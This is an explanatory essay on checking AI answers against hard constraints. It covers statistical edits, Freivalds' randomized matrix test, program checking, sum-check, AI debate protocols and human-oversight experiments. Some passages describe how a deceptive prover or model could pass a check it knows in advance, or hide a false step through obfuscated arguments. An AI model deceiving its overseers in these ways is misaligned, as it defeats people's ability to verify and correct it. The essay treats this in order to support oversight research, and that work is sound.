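# Rejecting AI answers by checking them against hard constraints

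## What does it mean to reject an answer without knowing the right one?

A person who cannot work out the right answer to a question can sometimes show that a proposed answer is wrong. An auditor who has never visited a firm can reject a balance sheet if the assets don't equal the liabilities plus the owners' equity, and a physicist who could not design an engine can reject a design that is supposed to give out more energy than it takes in. Both are relying on a *hard constraint*, a condition that every correct answer must meet. A *constraint check* tests whether an answer meets such a condition, without working out the answer from scratch. These checks matter for AI because AI systems now answer questions that the *overseer*, the person or system that decides whether to accept the answer, could not have answered alone.

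Casting out nines, a method that Indian and Persian mathematicians described about a thousand years ago, can show that a multiplication is wrong without giving the right answer. The checker adds up the digits of each number, and repeats this until one digit is left. For 127 × 46, the digits of both numbers add up to 10, which reduces to 1. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the digits of the product must also reduce to 1. An answer of 5832 reduces to 9, so the checker can reject it without multiplying 127 by 46. The correct answer, 5842, reduces to 1, but so does 5482, which is off by 360 but has the same digits in a different order.

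The method works because 10, 100 and 1000 all leave a remainder of 1 on division by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of the numbers multiplied, because (9n + a)(9m + b) is a multiple of 9 plus ab. Here 127 is 9 × 14 + 1 and 46 is 9 × 5 + 1, so the product must be one more than a multiple of 9. The number 5842 passes this check, but so do 5482, 10 and 1. The product must also exceed 100 × 40, which rules out 10 and 1. It must end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, but 5482 passes that check too. Division by 11 rules out 5482, because the product must leave a remainder of 1 and 5482 leaves 4.

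If every correct answer has property C and this answer lacks C, then this answer is not correct. This inference, called *modus tollens*, doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Concluding that an answer is correct because it has C is a fallacy, since wrong answers can have C too. *Definitions* (Morente-Oria, 2025), a guide to data validation for European statisticians, states that data that fail validation are certain to be incorrect, but that data that pass may still be incorrect. Passing can still be evidence that an answer is correct, and that evidence is stronger when fewer wrong answers would also have passed.

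### Hard constraints and soft indicators

That working rule holds only for some checks. Statistical offices have to clean thousands of survey forms without knowing the true figures, and they sort their checks by what a failure means. As de Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus explain in *The editing of statistical data* (2011), a hard edit is a rule that every valid record satisfies, such as the rule that a firm's total costs must equal the sum of its personnel, capital, transport and other costs. A form that breaks this rule must contain an error. A soft edit flags values that are unlikely but possible, such as a turnover per employee more than ten times last year's, since the firm may just have had an extraordinary year. The general name for the pattern behind a soft edit is a *soft indicator*. Correct answers usually show it, so its absence is a reason to suspect an answer but doesn't prove it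 wrong.

If a form breaks a hard edit, such as the rule that profit equals turnover minus total costs, at least one of the three figures is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which. The overseer can reject the form as a whole but cannot yet repair it.

Hard constraints can also miss errors that a soft indicator would catch. De Waal and colleagues note that an annual business survey may have about a hundred variables and thirty or more balance equations. If a firm fills in every amount in euros where the form asks for thousands of euros, each figure is a thousand times too large, but every equation still balances because all its terms are multiplied by the same number. The soft comparison with last year's turnover would flag the form.

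### How a check can go wrong

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. The *miss rate*, q, is the share of wrong answers that pass. It depends on the kinds of errors being made as well as on the check. For casting out nines, q is about one in nine if the wrong results are spread evenly over the whole numbers, but 100% if the only mistake is swapping two digits. The *false rejection rate*, r, is the share of correct answers that fail. For example, costs of 1.4 million and 1.4 million add up to 2.8 million. Correctly rounded to whole millions, this becomes 1 + 1 = 3, which a check for exact equality rejects.

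Logically, r should be zero, since a correct answer cannot break a condition that all correct answers meet. In practice, a violation counts against the answer only if certain other things, called *auxiliary assumptions*, are also true. For example, an overseer who miscopies 127 as 128 will find that the correct product fails the check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who verify the claims of language models, accounts for such mistakes by stating its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. A mistake can change the verdict in either direction, so human error can raise both q and r.

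The *specification* is the written statement of what the answer must satisfy, such as the line on the survey form that asks for thousands of euros. A loose specification can make a soft indicator look like a hard constraint. Morente-Oria's example of a hard edit is that children cannot be older than their parents. This is true of biological parents, but a man's second wife may be younger than his son. If the form counts her as a parent, the rule will reject a correct record.

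### Recomputing, plausibility and second opinions

An overseer could also recompute the answer and compare the two results. This catches far more errors than casting out nines does, but it requires the ability to work out the answer, which the overseer lacked in the first place. A mismatch may also mean that the overseer's calculation is wrong.

Judging plausibility is easier for the overseer but less informative. For example, the numbers 5482 and 5842 look equally plausible. Prose is even harder to judge this way, because the features that make an answer look right have little to do with whether it is right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, though a wrong answer can have both.

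If a colleague or another AI model disagrees with an AI's answer, at least one of the two is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, in which case both give the same wrong answer. A constraint check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, though someone still has to get the constraint right.

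### Why overseers of AI need to be able to reject

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor cannot judge directly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes these as systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have proposed protocols such as a debate between two models before a human judge, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production.

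Bowman and colleagues also ran an early experiment using questions on which a language model does better than ordinary people but still makes frequent mistakes. Five people answered 100 specialist exam questions from a test called MMLU. Another five answered 100 questions from QuALITY, a test about long stories, without enough time to read the stories. Excluding one unusually strong participant in each group, people who chatted freely with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This encouraging result suggested that people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

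Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, and doubted that questioning the model had exposed its errors. On MMLU, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for people who ended with a wrong one. People did best when they had not consulted the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If questioning exposed errors, more of it should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. In this way, a human and a model can together outscore either one alone without anyone catching a mistake, and the advantage fades as models become able to answer whatever the human can.

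The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. Hard questions would produce long conversations and wrong answers whatever strategy people followed. Deferral also doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY, where the transcripts showed no such pattern and nobody could have known the answers beforehand.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-3.5 got 75% of the questions right when asked directly. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with the model. Before these discussions, participants got 55% right on their own. Those who only chatted with the model reached 69%, significantly less than they would have scored by copying its direct answers. Those who also read the model's arguments for both options reached 73%, about the same as the model's own score.

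Each of the 192 participants faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined those 72 conversations in *Confirmation bias*, the longer version of the paper. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer by itself, and in 12 more, the correct answer was due to accident, prior knowledge or luck. In the other 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it from several angles, or did both. Catching a contradiction is a constraint check, since two incompatible statements cannot both be true, but it would not expose a model whose wrong claims were consistent with each other.

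People had better conditions in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Roughly half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list did not help. People with it scored 73%, people without it scored 74%, and the model scored 75%. Another ten people, who searched the web without seeing the model's answers, scored 73%.

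More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong, though the rise was smaller in those cases. This may be because they treated a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant noted finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. This is the same mistake as accepting 5482 because it passed. The research could easily miss a wrong answer, since experts judged only 39% of GPT-4's suggested points likely to lead a layperson towards the right one.

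These results are limited because the models date from 2023 and the judges were laypeople, and Recchia and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about stronger protocols. The questions had two options, so rejecting one answer identified the other, and the experiments never tested rejection by itself. Participants also weren't given a hard constraint to check answers against. Still, the experiments support the need for something firmer than a general search for errors.

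Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they showed people the two likeliest answers of a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions where the model's confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the gain came mostly where the model's suggestions were correct, with no significant improvement where they were wrong. Experience alone does not seem to fix this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with an advisor, usually an AI. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust an always-right AI 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%. A failed constraint check is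 one of the few kinds of feedback available to an overseer who has no answer key.

Rejecting an answer is also psychologically hard, because it leaves the overseer without one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult an AI declined 6% of the time, even though its advice was almost always wrong. In a later experiment, access to such advice cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

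An overseer can use rejections to estimate how often a model is right without knowing the right answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can say that it is not a heart disease. Suppose each multiple-choice question has four options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the overseer asks a randomly chosen specialist whether the answer falls in his or her field, and keeps the questions on which the specialist says no. A wrong answer from the model will match the excluded option only one time in three, so this is a poor check on single answers (a wrong answer passes with probability q = 2/3). But because q is known, the overseer can correct for it. If the model is right on a share A of the questions, it avoids the excluded option on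 a share w = A + (1 − A) × 2/3, so A = 3w − 2. (With K options, A = (K − 1)w − (K − 2).) A model that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time is therefore right about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, the overseer needs nearly four times as many questions to get an estimate as precise as one based on known correct answers. The estimate also assumes that the specialists' rejections are sound, and it does not show which of the model's surviving answers are right.

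## How much error can a cheap check catch in principle?

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The overseer runs a check that never rejects a correct answer (r = 0) and passes one wrong answer in five (q = 0.2). All 60 correct answers pass, and so do 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so 60 of the 68 answers that pass are correct. A pass therefore raises the overseer's confidence in an answer from 60% to about 88%. If the check instead passes nine wrong answers in ten (q = 0.9), 36 wrong answers pass and confidence rises only to 62.5%.

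### What a pass or a failure is worth

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of correct answers for each wrong one. If a share p of the answers is correct, the odds before the check are p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 in the example. Correct answers pass with probability 1 − r and wrong ones with probability q, so:

odds after a pass = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/q

odds after a failure = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − q)

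*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the first formula from Bayes' rule, and the second follows in the same way. A check that passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate multiplies the odds by 1, so passing it is no evidence that an answer is correct. Both formulas assume that q and r don't depend on how the answer was produced, which is no longer true once a system has adapted to the check.

A failed answer is certainly wrong if r is exactly zero, but if r is only close to zero, the chance that it is wrong depends heavily on the system's record. If 2% of correct answers fail (r = 0.02) and 20% of wrong answers pass (q = 0.2), then out of 1,000 answers from a system that is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), 12 correct answers and 320 wrong ones fail. Fewer than 4% of the rejected answers are correct. If the system is right 99% of the time, about 20 of the 990 correct answers and 8 of the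 10 wrong ones fail, so about 71% of the answers the same check rejects are correct. A failed answer is more likely to be wrong than right only if p × r is smaller than (1 − p) × (1 − q).

In practice r can be much larger than 2%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. On 500 mathematics problems, a program that compared final answers with an answer key rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and passed no wrong ones. (Such programs can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.) An AI judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote checking programs for tasks such as repairing code or handling a bank customer's request. The best programs, written by GPT-6 Astra, failed to accept 32.6% of correct solutions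 and failed to reject 5.4% of wrong ones, with crashes counted as errors. The table applies the two formulas to these rates, again assuming that 60% of answers are correct.

| Check | r | q | Share correct after a pass | Share correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example above | 0 | 20% | 88% | 0 |
| Second example above | 0 | 90% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Comparison with an answer key | 10.4% | 0 | 100% | 13% |
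| AI judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 79% | 27% |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 5.4% | 95% | 34% |

About a third of the solutions that fail GPT-6 Astra's programs would thus be correct. In the records that *VerifierBench* analysed, most false rejections came from programs that failed every solution to their task, right or wrong. Such a program has r = 1 and q = 0, so a failure multiplies the odds by 1/1 and is no evidence that the solution is wrong. One of these programs rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless database query. An overseer can detect a program like this by running it on a single solution known to be correct.

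The share p also varies by question and is lowest on the hardest ones. Suppose a model gets a hard question right on 1% of its attempts, and the overseer lets it try again until an answer passes the check with r = 0 and q = 0.2. The first answer to pass is correct with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or only about 5%. More attempts don't help because, as *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out, the accuracy of the accepted answer settles at the share of passing answers that are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematical training data, where answers that took more attempts to pass were more often found to be wrong on closer inspection.

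Additional checks help if they catch different errors. If wrong answers pass each of k checks independently with probability q, only a share qᵏ passes all of them. Ten independent checks that each miss half of all errors would together miss about one in a thousand. But checks often miss the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each graded by eight AI judges. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of them. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently at that rate. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%.

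### Errors that satisfy every equation

When the constraints are equations, we can work out exactly which errors will pass. Suppose a firm reports seven figures: personnel, capital, transport and other costs, total costs, turnover and profit. Total costs must equal the sum of the four kinds of cost, and profit must equal turnover minus total costs. Someone who invents the whole report can choose five of the figures freely and calculate the other two. In general, if n figures must satisfy k independent linear equations, the reports that pass form a space with n − k dimensions, and the true report is a single point in it. (Equations are independent if none follows from the others.) For the business surveys described earlier, which have about a hundred variables and thirty balance equations, this space has about seventy dimensions.

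A report can pass the check if its errors cancel. A firm that overstates personnel costs by €50,000 and understates transport costs by €50,000 reports the right total and satisfies both equations. So does a firm that understates turnover and profit by the same amount. In general, if the true figures x satisfy the equations Mx = b, a report x + e with errors e satisfies them exactly when Me = 0. Rules such as "costs cannot be negative" limit how large these undetected errors can be, but they rarely reduce the dimension of the set of such errors.

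A check can still catch most honest mistakes when n − k is large. A single mistyped cost breaks the sum, however small the error, and two unrelated mistakes seldom cancel. The size of n − k matters more when errors follow a pattern or when someone chooses them so that the equations still hold.

Patterned errors also occur in computers. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is the main computation in running a language model. To get each number in the product of matrices A and B, the computer takes one row of A and one column of B, multiplies the first number in the row by the first in the column, the second by the second and so on, and adds up the results. A standard safeguard, the Huang-Abraham scheme, uses A and B to calculate what each row and column of the product should add up to, which is much quicker than computing the product.

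*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives a small example of an error that this safeguard misses. If A has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (1, −6) and (1, 6), the product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). A common memory fault swaps the two columns, giving (6, 5) and (6, 7). The rows still add up to 11 and 13, and both columns still add up to 12, so the wrong product passes.

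Only three of these four sums are independent, because the row sums and the column sums must have the same grand total. Three equations for four numbers leave one dimension of errors that the sums can't detect. These errors add any number t to the top left and bottom right entries and subtract t from the other two. The column swap is the case t = 1. Larger matrices leave many more dimensions unchecked. A product with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries and 1,999 independent sums, which leaves 998,001 dimensions of undetected errors. Ji and colleagues note that catching every error with fixed sums would take as many independent equations as there are entries, which amounts to checking every entry.

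### Testing a matrix product with coin flips

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much better test, which uses random numbers. The overseer has A, B and a claimed product C, all with n rows and n columns, and proceeds as follows:

1. Flip a coin n times to get a list v of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by v, which gives a list of n numbers, and multiply A by that list.
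3. Multiply C by v.
4. Reject C if the two resulting lists differ.

Calculating the product in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, since each of the n² entries needs n of them. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n², and the test does this three times. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. (The saving is smaller against the fastest known methods of matrix multiplication, which in theory need only about n to the power 2.37.)

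A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic, because multiplying v by B and then by A gives the same list as multiplying v by AB, so r = 0. To see how often a wrong product passes, suppose C has an error of size d in row i and column j. The error in the i-th number of the final list is then d × vⱼ + s, where s is the effect of any other errors in that row. Suppose the overseer has flipped every coin except the j-th, which fixes s. If the last coin gives 0, the error in the i-th number is s, and if it gives 1, the error is s + d. These cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 rounds with fresh coins with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576, and those rounds take 60 million multiplications for n = 1,000.

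This check catches the swapped columns when v = (1, 0). Multiplying v by B gives (1, 1), and multiplying that by A gives (5, 7). The swapped matrix gives (6, 6), so the overseer rejects it. The overseer also catches the swap with (0, 1). The swap passes for (0, 0), where every product is zero, and for (1, 1), which adds up each row as the Huang-Abraham scheme does. It therefore passes exactly half the time.

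The test can lower its chance of missing an error below 1/2 per round by drawing its random numbers from a larger set than 0 and 1. *Maverick* (2026), a proposal for checking language-model computations run on someone else's machine, draws them from a large finite number system. A wrong product then passes a single round with a probability of at most one divided by the size of that system. *Maverick* also notes that the test saves no work when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single list of numbers, because the test then takes about as much work as the task. A check of this kind saves much work only when the task takes much longer to do than its inputs and output take to read.

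When a computer rounds its results, the two lists may differ slightly even if the product is correct, so the overseer has to allow a small difference. Too small an allowance raises r above zero, and too large an allowance lets small errors pass.

### Known checks and hidden checks

The limit of 1/2 applies to every wrong matrix, including one designed by a deceiver who fully understands the method. For casting out nines, q depends on which kinds of errors occur, but the randomness in Freivalds' test comes from the overseer's coin flips, so the overseer doesn't need to know how errors arise.

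The guarantee requires the overseer to flip the coins after the answer is fixed. Suppose the deceiver knows that the third number in v will be 0. The third column of C then has no effect on the result, so the deceiver can fill it with anything. A deceiver who knows all 20 lists in advance has far more freedom. Each list imposes n equations on C, so for n = 1,000 the lists impose at most 20,000 equations on a million entries. The deceiver can choose at least 980,000 of those entries freely and solve for the rest, and the resulting false product will pass every time. For this deceiver q would be 100%, even though the overseer's calculations would be the same.

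A *hidden check* is one that the overseer chooses at random or keeps secret until the answer is fixed. Secrecy without randomness is weaker, because a deceiver may guess the check or learn it from earlier rejections. Making new random choices for each answer avoids this problem. Even if a deceiver submits 1,000 wrong products one after another, the chance that any of them passes 20 newly randomized rounds is less than one in a thousand.

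Randomness seems hard to do without. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) reports that researchers had tried extensively to remove it from Freivalds' test without losing the speed, but had only partly succeeded. They could reduce the number of coin flips, or avoid them by using impractically large numbers. A fixed check can still be very useful against accidental errors, but it lacks the random test's guarantee against someone who knows the check.

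### Checking a program by its other answers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this kind of test in the late 1980s under the name *program checking*. Their checker examines one output of a program that may contain bugs, and it can run the program on other inputs of its choice. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's definition. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must output "CORRECT" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, where the user chooses k. If the answer being checked is wrong, the checker must output "BUGGY" with at least the same probability. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the definition permits either verdict, so the checker may reject a correct answer.

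Kompella and Adleman require a checker's own work to be much faster than solving the problem, which rules out running a second, correct program and comparing the results. Their example is finding the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m, a calculation on which the RSA encryption system depends. Suppose a program is asked for the remainder when 3⁵ is divided by 7 and returns 6 instead of 5. The checker uses the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. It picks f at random, say 2, and asks the program for the remainders of 3² and 3⁷. The program correctly returns 2 and 3. But 6 × 2 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 rather than 3, so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

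A program that returned 1 for every input would pass this test, since 1 × 1 = 1. The full checker therefore begins with cases it can work out itself, such as a¹ = a. It then tests the program on random exponents of increasing length, using the shorter ones to check the longer ones. The checker combines the program's answers with the one in question only after the program has done well on most of these tests. The number of multiplications in a direct calculation grows with the number of digits in b, while the checker's own work grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of digits.

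The calls to the program also take time, and *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that a Blum–Kannan checker can take longer overall than the original calculation. The method assumes the program is a fixed function, whose answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. Someone who remembers the earlier questions could tailor later answers to them.

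### How a weak checker can test a much stronger prover

An *interactive proof* drops that restriction. A *prover*, who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying, tries to convince a much weaker checker of a claim. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) describes a simple case. The prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was, without having to work out how to compare the networks. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same network with different labels, the prover can only guess and will be right half the time.

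The sum-check protocol applies the same principle to very long sums. The prover claims to know the total of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. A polynomial is a formula made by adding and multiplying variables, and with 100 of them there are more than 10³⁰ combinations. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) illustrate the protocol with f(x, y) = x + y, keeping only remainders on division by 7. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true total is 4. Suppose the prover claims it is 5.

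1. The checker asks for the formula g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), in which x is still open. The true formula is 2x + 1, but then g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 3 = 4, which contradicts the claim. The prover has to send a false formula, such as 3x + 1.
2. The checker confirms that 1 + 4 = 5 and draws a random value for x from 0 to 6, say 5. The false formula gives 16, which leaves a remainder of 2, while the true formula gives 11, which leaves 4. The prover now has to defend the false claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 2.
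3. The checker asks for the formula h(y) = f(5, y). The true one is 5 + y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, which again leaves 4. The prover sends 2y, whose values add up to 2.
4. The checker confirms this sum and draws a random value for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 6. The checker calculates f(5, 3) = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, and rejects the claim.

After sending a false formula, the prover must keep lying until the checker can test the last formula directly. The prover escapes only if the checker happens to draw a number at which the false formula and the true one agree. Two different formulas of the form ax + b agree at no more than one of the seven numbers, so the chance of escape is at most 1/7 in each round and 2/7 overall. In general, the chance is at most md/P, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable and P is the prime number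 used for the remainders. With 100 variables, d = 1 and a 128-bit prime, the chance is less than one in 10³⁶, and the checker needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of f.

The order of the steps matters as much here as in Freivalds' test. If the prover knew in advance that the checker would draw x = 5, it could send the formula 5x in the first step. The formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed 5, and its value at x = 5 is 25, which leaves a remainder of 4, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from then on, and the false total would pass.

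Adi Shamir extended the sum-check protocol to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. The prover may need that long too. According to the MIT notes, later protocols are *doubly efficient*, meaning that an honest prover does not need vastly more time than the original calculation, while the checker does far less work. These protocols cover calculations that can run largely in parallel.

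### From exact claims to human judgement

All these tests require a claim in exact mathematical form. Freivalds' test can show that a machine multiplied two matrices correctly, but not that they were the right matrices to multiply. Sum-check also requires a formula that can be evaluated at values the original question doesn't use, as when the checker set x to 5 although the question involved only 0 and 1. A person's judgement that a contract clause is fair or unfair can't be evaluated at x = 5, so sum-check can't be used on it.

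In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) explain that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false when a computation relies on a "black box", a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. They treat human judgement as a black box. To make up for the missing mathematical structure, they use two AI models that compete before a judge. In the simplest version, the first model writes out every step of its reasoning, and the second points to one step as wrong. A human judges only that step, so the amount of human judgement stays the same however long the reasoning is. The first model wins if its reasoning is sound, whatever its opponent does, but an honest opponent can win by pointing to an error if there is one.

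This result rests on strong assumptions. The first model must be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The honest model must accurately predict what human judges will decide about any step. Part of the method also questions separate copies of a model that cannot communicate with each other. When people's judgements vary, the final answer must not depend too much on any one of them. An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because a single mistake reverses it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

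If the first model is allowed to leave most of its argument unwritten, it can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent cannot find the false one, even if the opponent knows one is false. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve for a wider class of questions.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a newer protocol and calculate how much error it can catch. In their example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and a model reports that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the model has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those it listed as supporting the claim. An opponent who picks one of the listed papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding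 a false report. The chance that twenty independent picks all miss is at most about 0.3%.

A random check is much less likely to catch a decisive error if the model reports that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. One false report is then enough to reverse the conclusion, and checking one of those 50 papers at random finds it only 1 time in 50. The protocol therefore lets the opponent win outright if it can show that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few pieces of evidence. As a result, the protocol cannot establish some true claims with narrow margins.

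The chance of catching an error also shrinks as an argument gets deeper. If each paper's reliability depends on further claims of the same kind, and those claims depend on others, the opponent has to pick correctly at every level. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of five levels, only about 1 in 1,000 attempts reaches a false claim that a human can judge. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on such arguments.

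## When a result breaks an accepted law, which of the two is wrong?

Freivalds' test and the sum-check protocol check an answer against mathematics that nobody doubts. A check against a law of nature is less secure because the law was inferred from experiments and the check relies on measurements. If a result violates the law, the error may be in the result, the law or an auxiliary assumption, such as the assumption that a clock was accurate.

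Philosophers call this difficulty the *Duhem–Quine problem*. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described it in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it from physics to all knowledge. If a result, a law and some auxiliary assumptions cannot all be true together, the contradiction proves that at least one of them is false, but as Duhem wrote, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts one of his examples. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and an experiment by Léon Foucault indicated the opposite. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so physicists could have kept the particle theory by changing those assumptions.

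Quine added that people could keep any belief, if necessary by dismissing contrary evidence as a hallucination. He didn't think this was reasonable, but others concluded that evidence alone never gives us grounds to fault a theory. Laudan objects in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that this conclusion treats everything logically possible as reasonable.

The result and the law are rarely equally likely to be wrong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one careful experiment in 100 has an unnoticed fault that would produce the violation, and that the chance of the law failing under these conditions is one in a million. A fault is then about 10,000 times as likely as a broken law. If a second experiment with separate equipment finds the same violation, both experiments would need a fault, which has a one-in-10,000 chance, and the ratio drops to about 100. A third such experiment makes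 a broken law about as likely as three faults. But if all three experiments rely on the same clock, the second and third don't test whether the clock is right.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through almost everything. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011, after recording more than 15,000 neutrinos, the OPERA physicists announced that the particles were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, a difference in speed of about 25 parts in a million. The gap was at least five times the estimated uncertainty, so chance was a poor explanation. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time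 of neutrinos* (2011), months of checks had found no fault in the equipment.

The speed of light had held up very well as a limit, but direct tests were weaker for neutrinos with energies like those in OPERA. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) lists the earlier results. Neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, but they had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's neutrinos. At high energies, an earlier experiment had excluded only differences above 40 parts in a million, so it did not rule out OPERA's result of 25 parts in a million.

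A week after the announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, took the claimed speed as given and worked out what else would follow. An electrically charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water loses energy by giving off a glow. Cohen and Glashow calculated that a neutrino moving faster than light in empty space would lose energy in a similar way, by creating pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's positively charged counterpart). Each pair would take about three quarters of the neutrino's energy. With energies in GeV, a standard unit for fast particles, a neutrino that left CERN with energy E₀ would reach Italy with an energy E given by:

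1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/12.5⁵

A neutrino that started with 17.5 GeV, the beam's average, would arrive with about 12.1 GeV, and one that started with 50 GeV would arrive with just under 12.5 GeV. Hardly any neutrino could arrive with more than 12.5 GeV, so physicists could check OPERA's result against this limit without timing the neutrinos.

Cohen and Glashow's argument also depends on auxiliary assumptions. *On the generality of the Cohen and Glashow constraints* (2011) finds that the argument is hard to evade unless conservation of energy and momentum fails, or a neutrino's speed depends on its energy in a very peculiar way. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) objects that no theoretical argument can disprove an experiment, and that only another group's failure to repeat it can.

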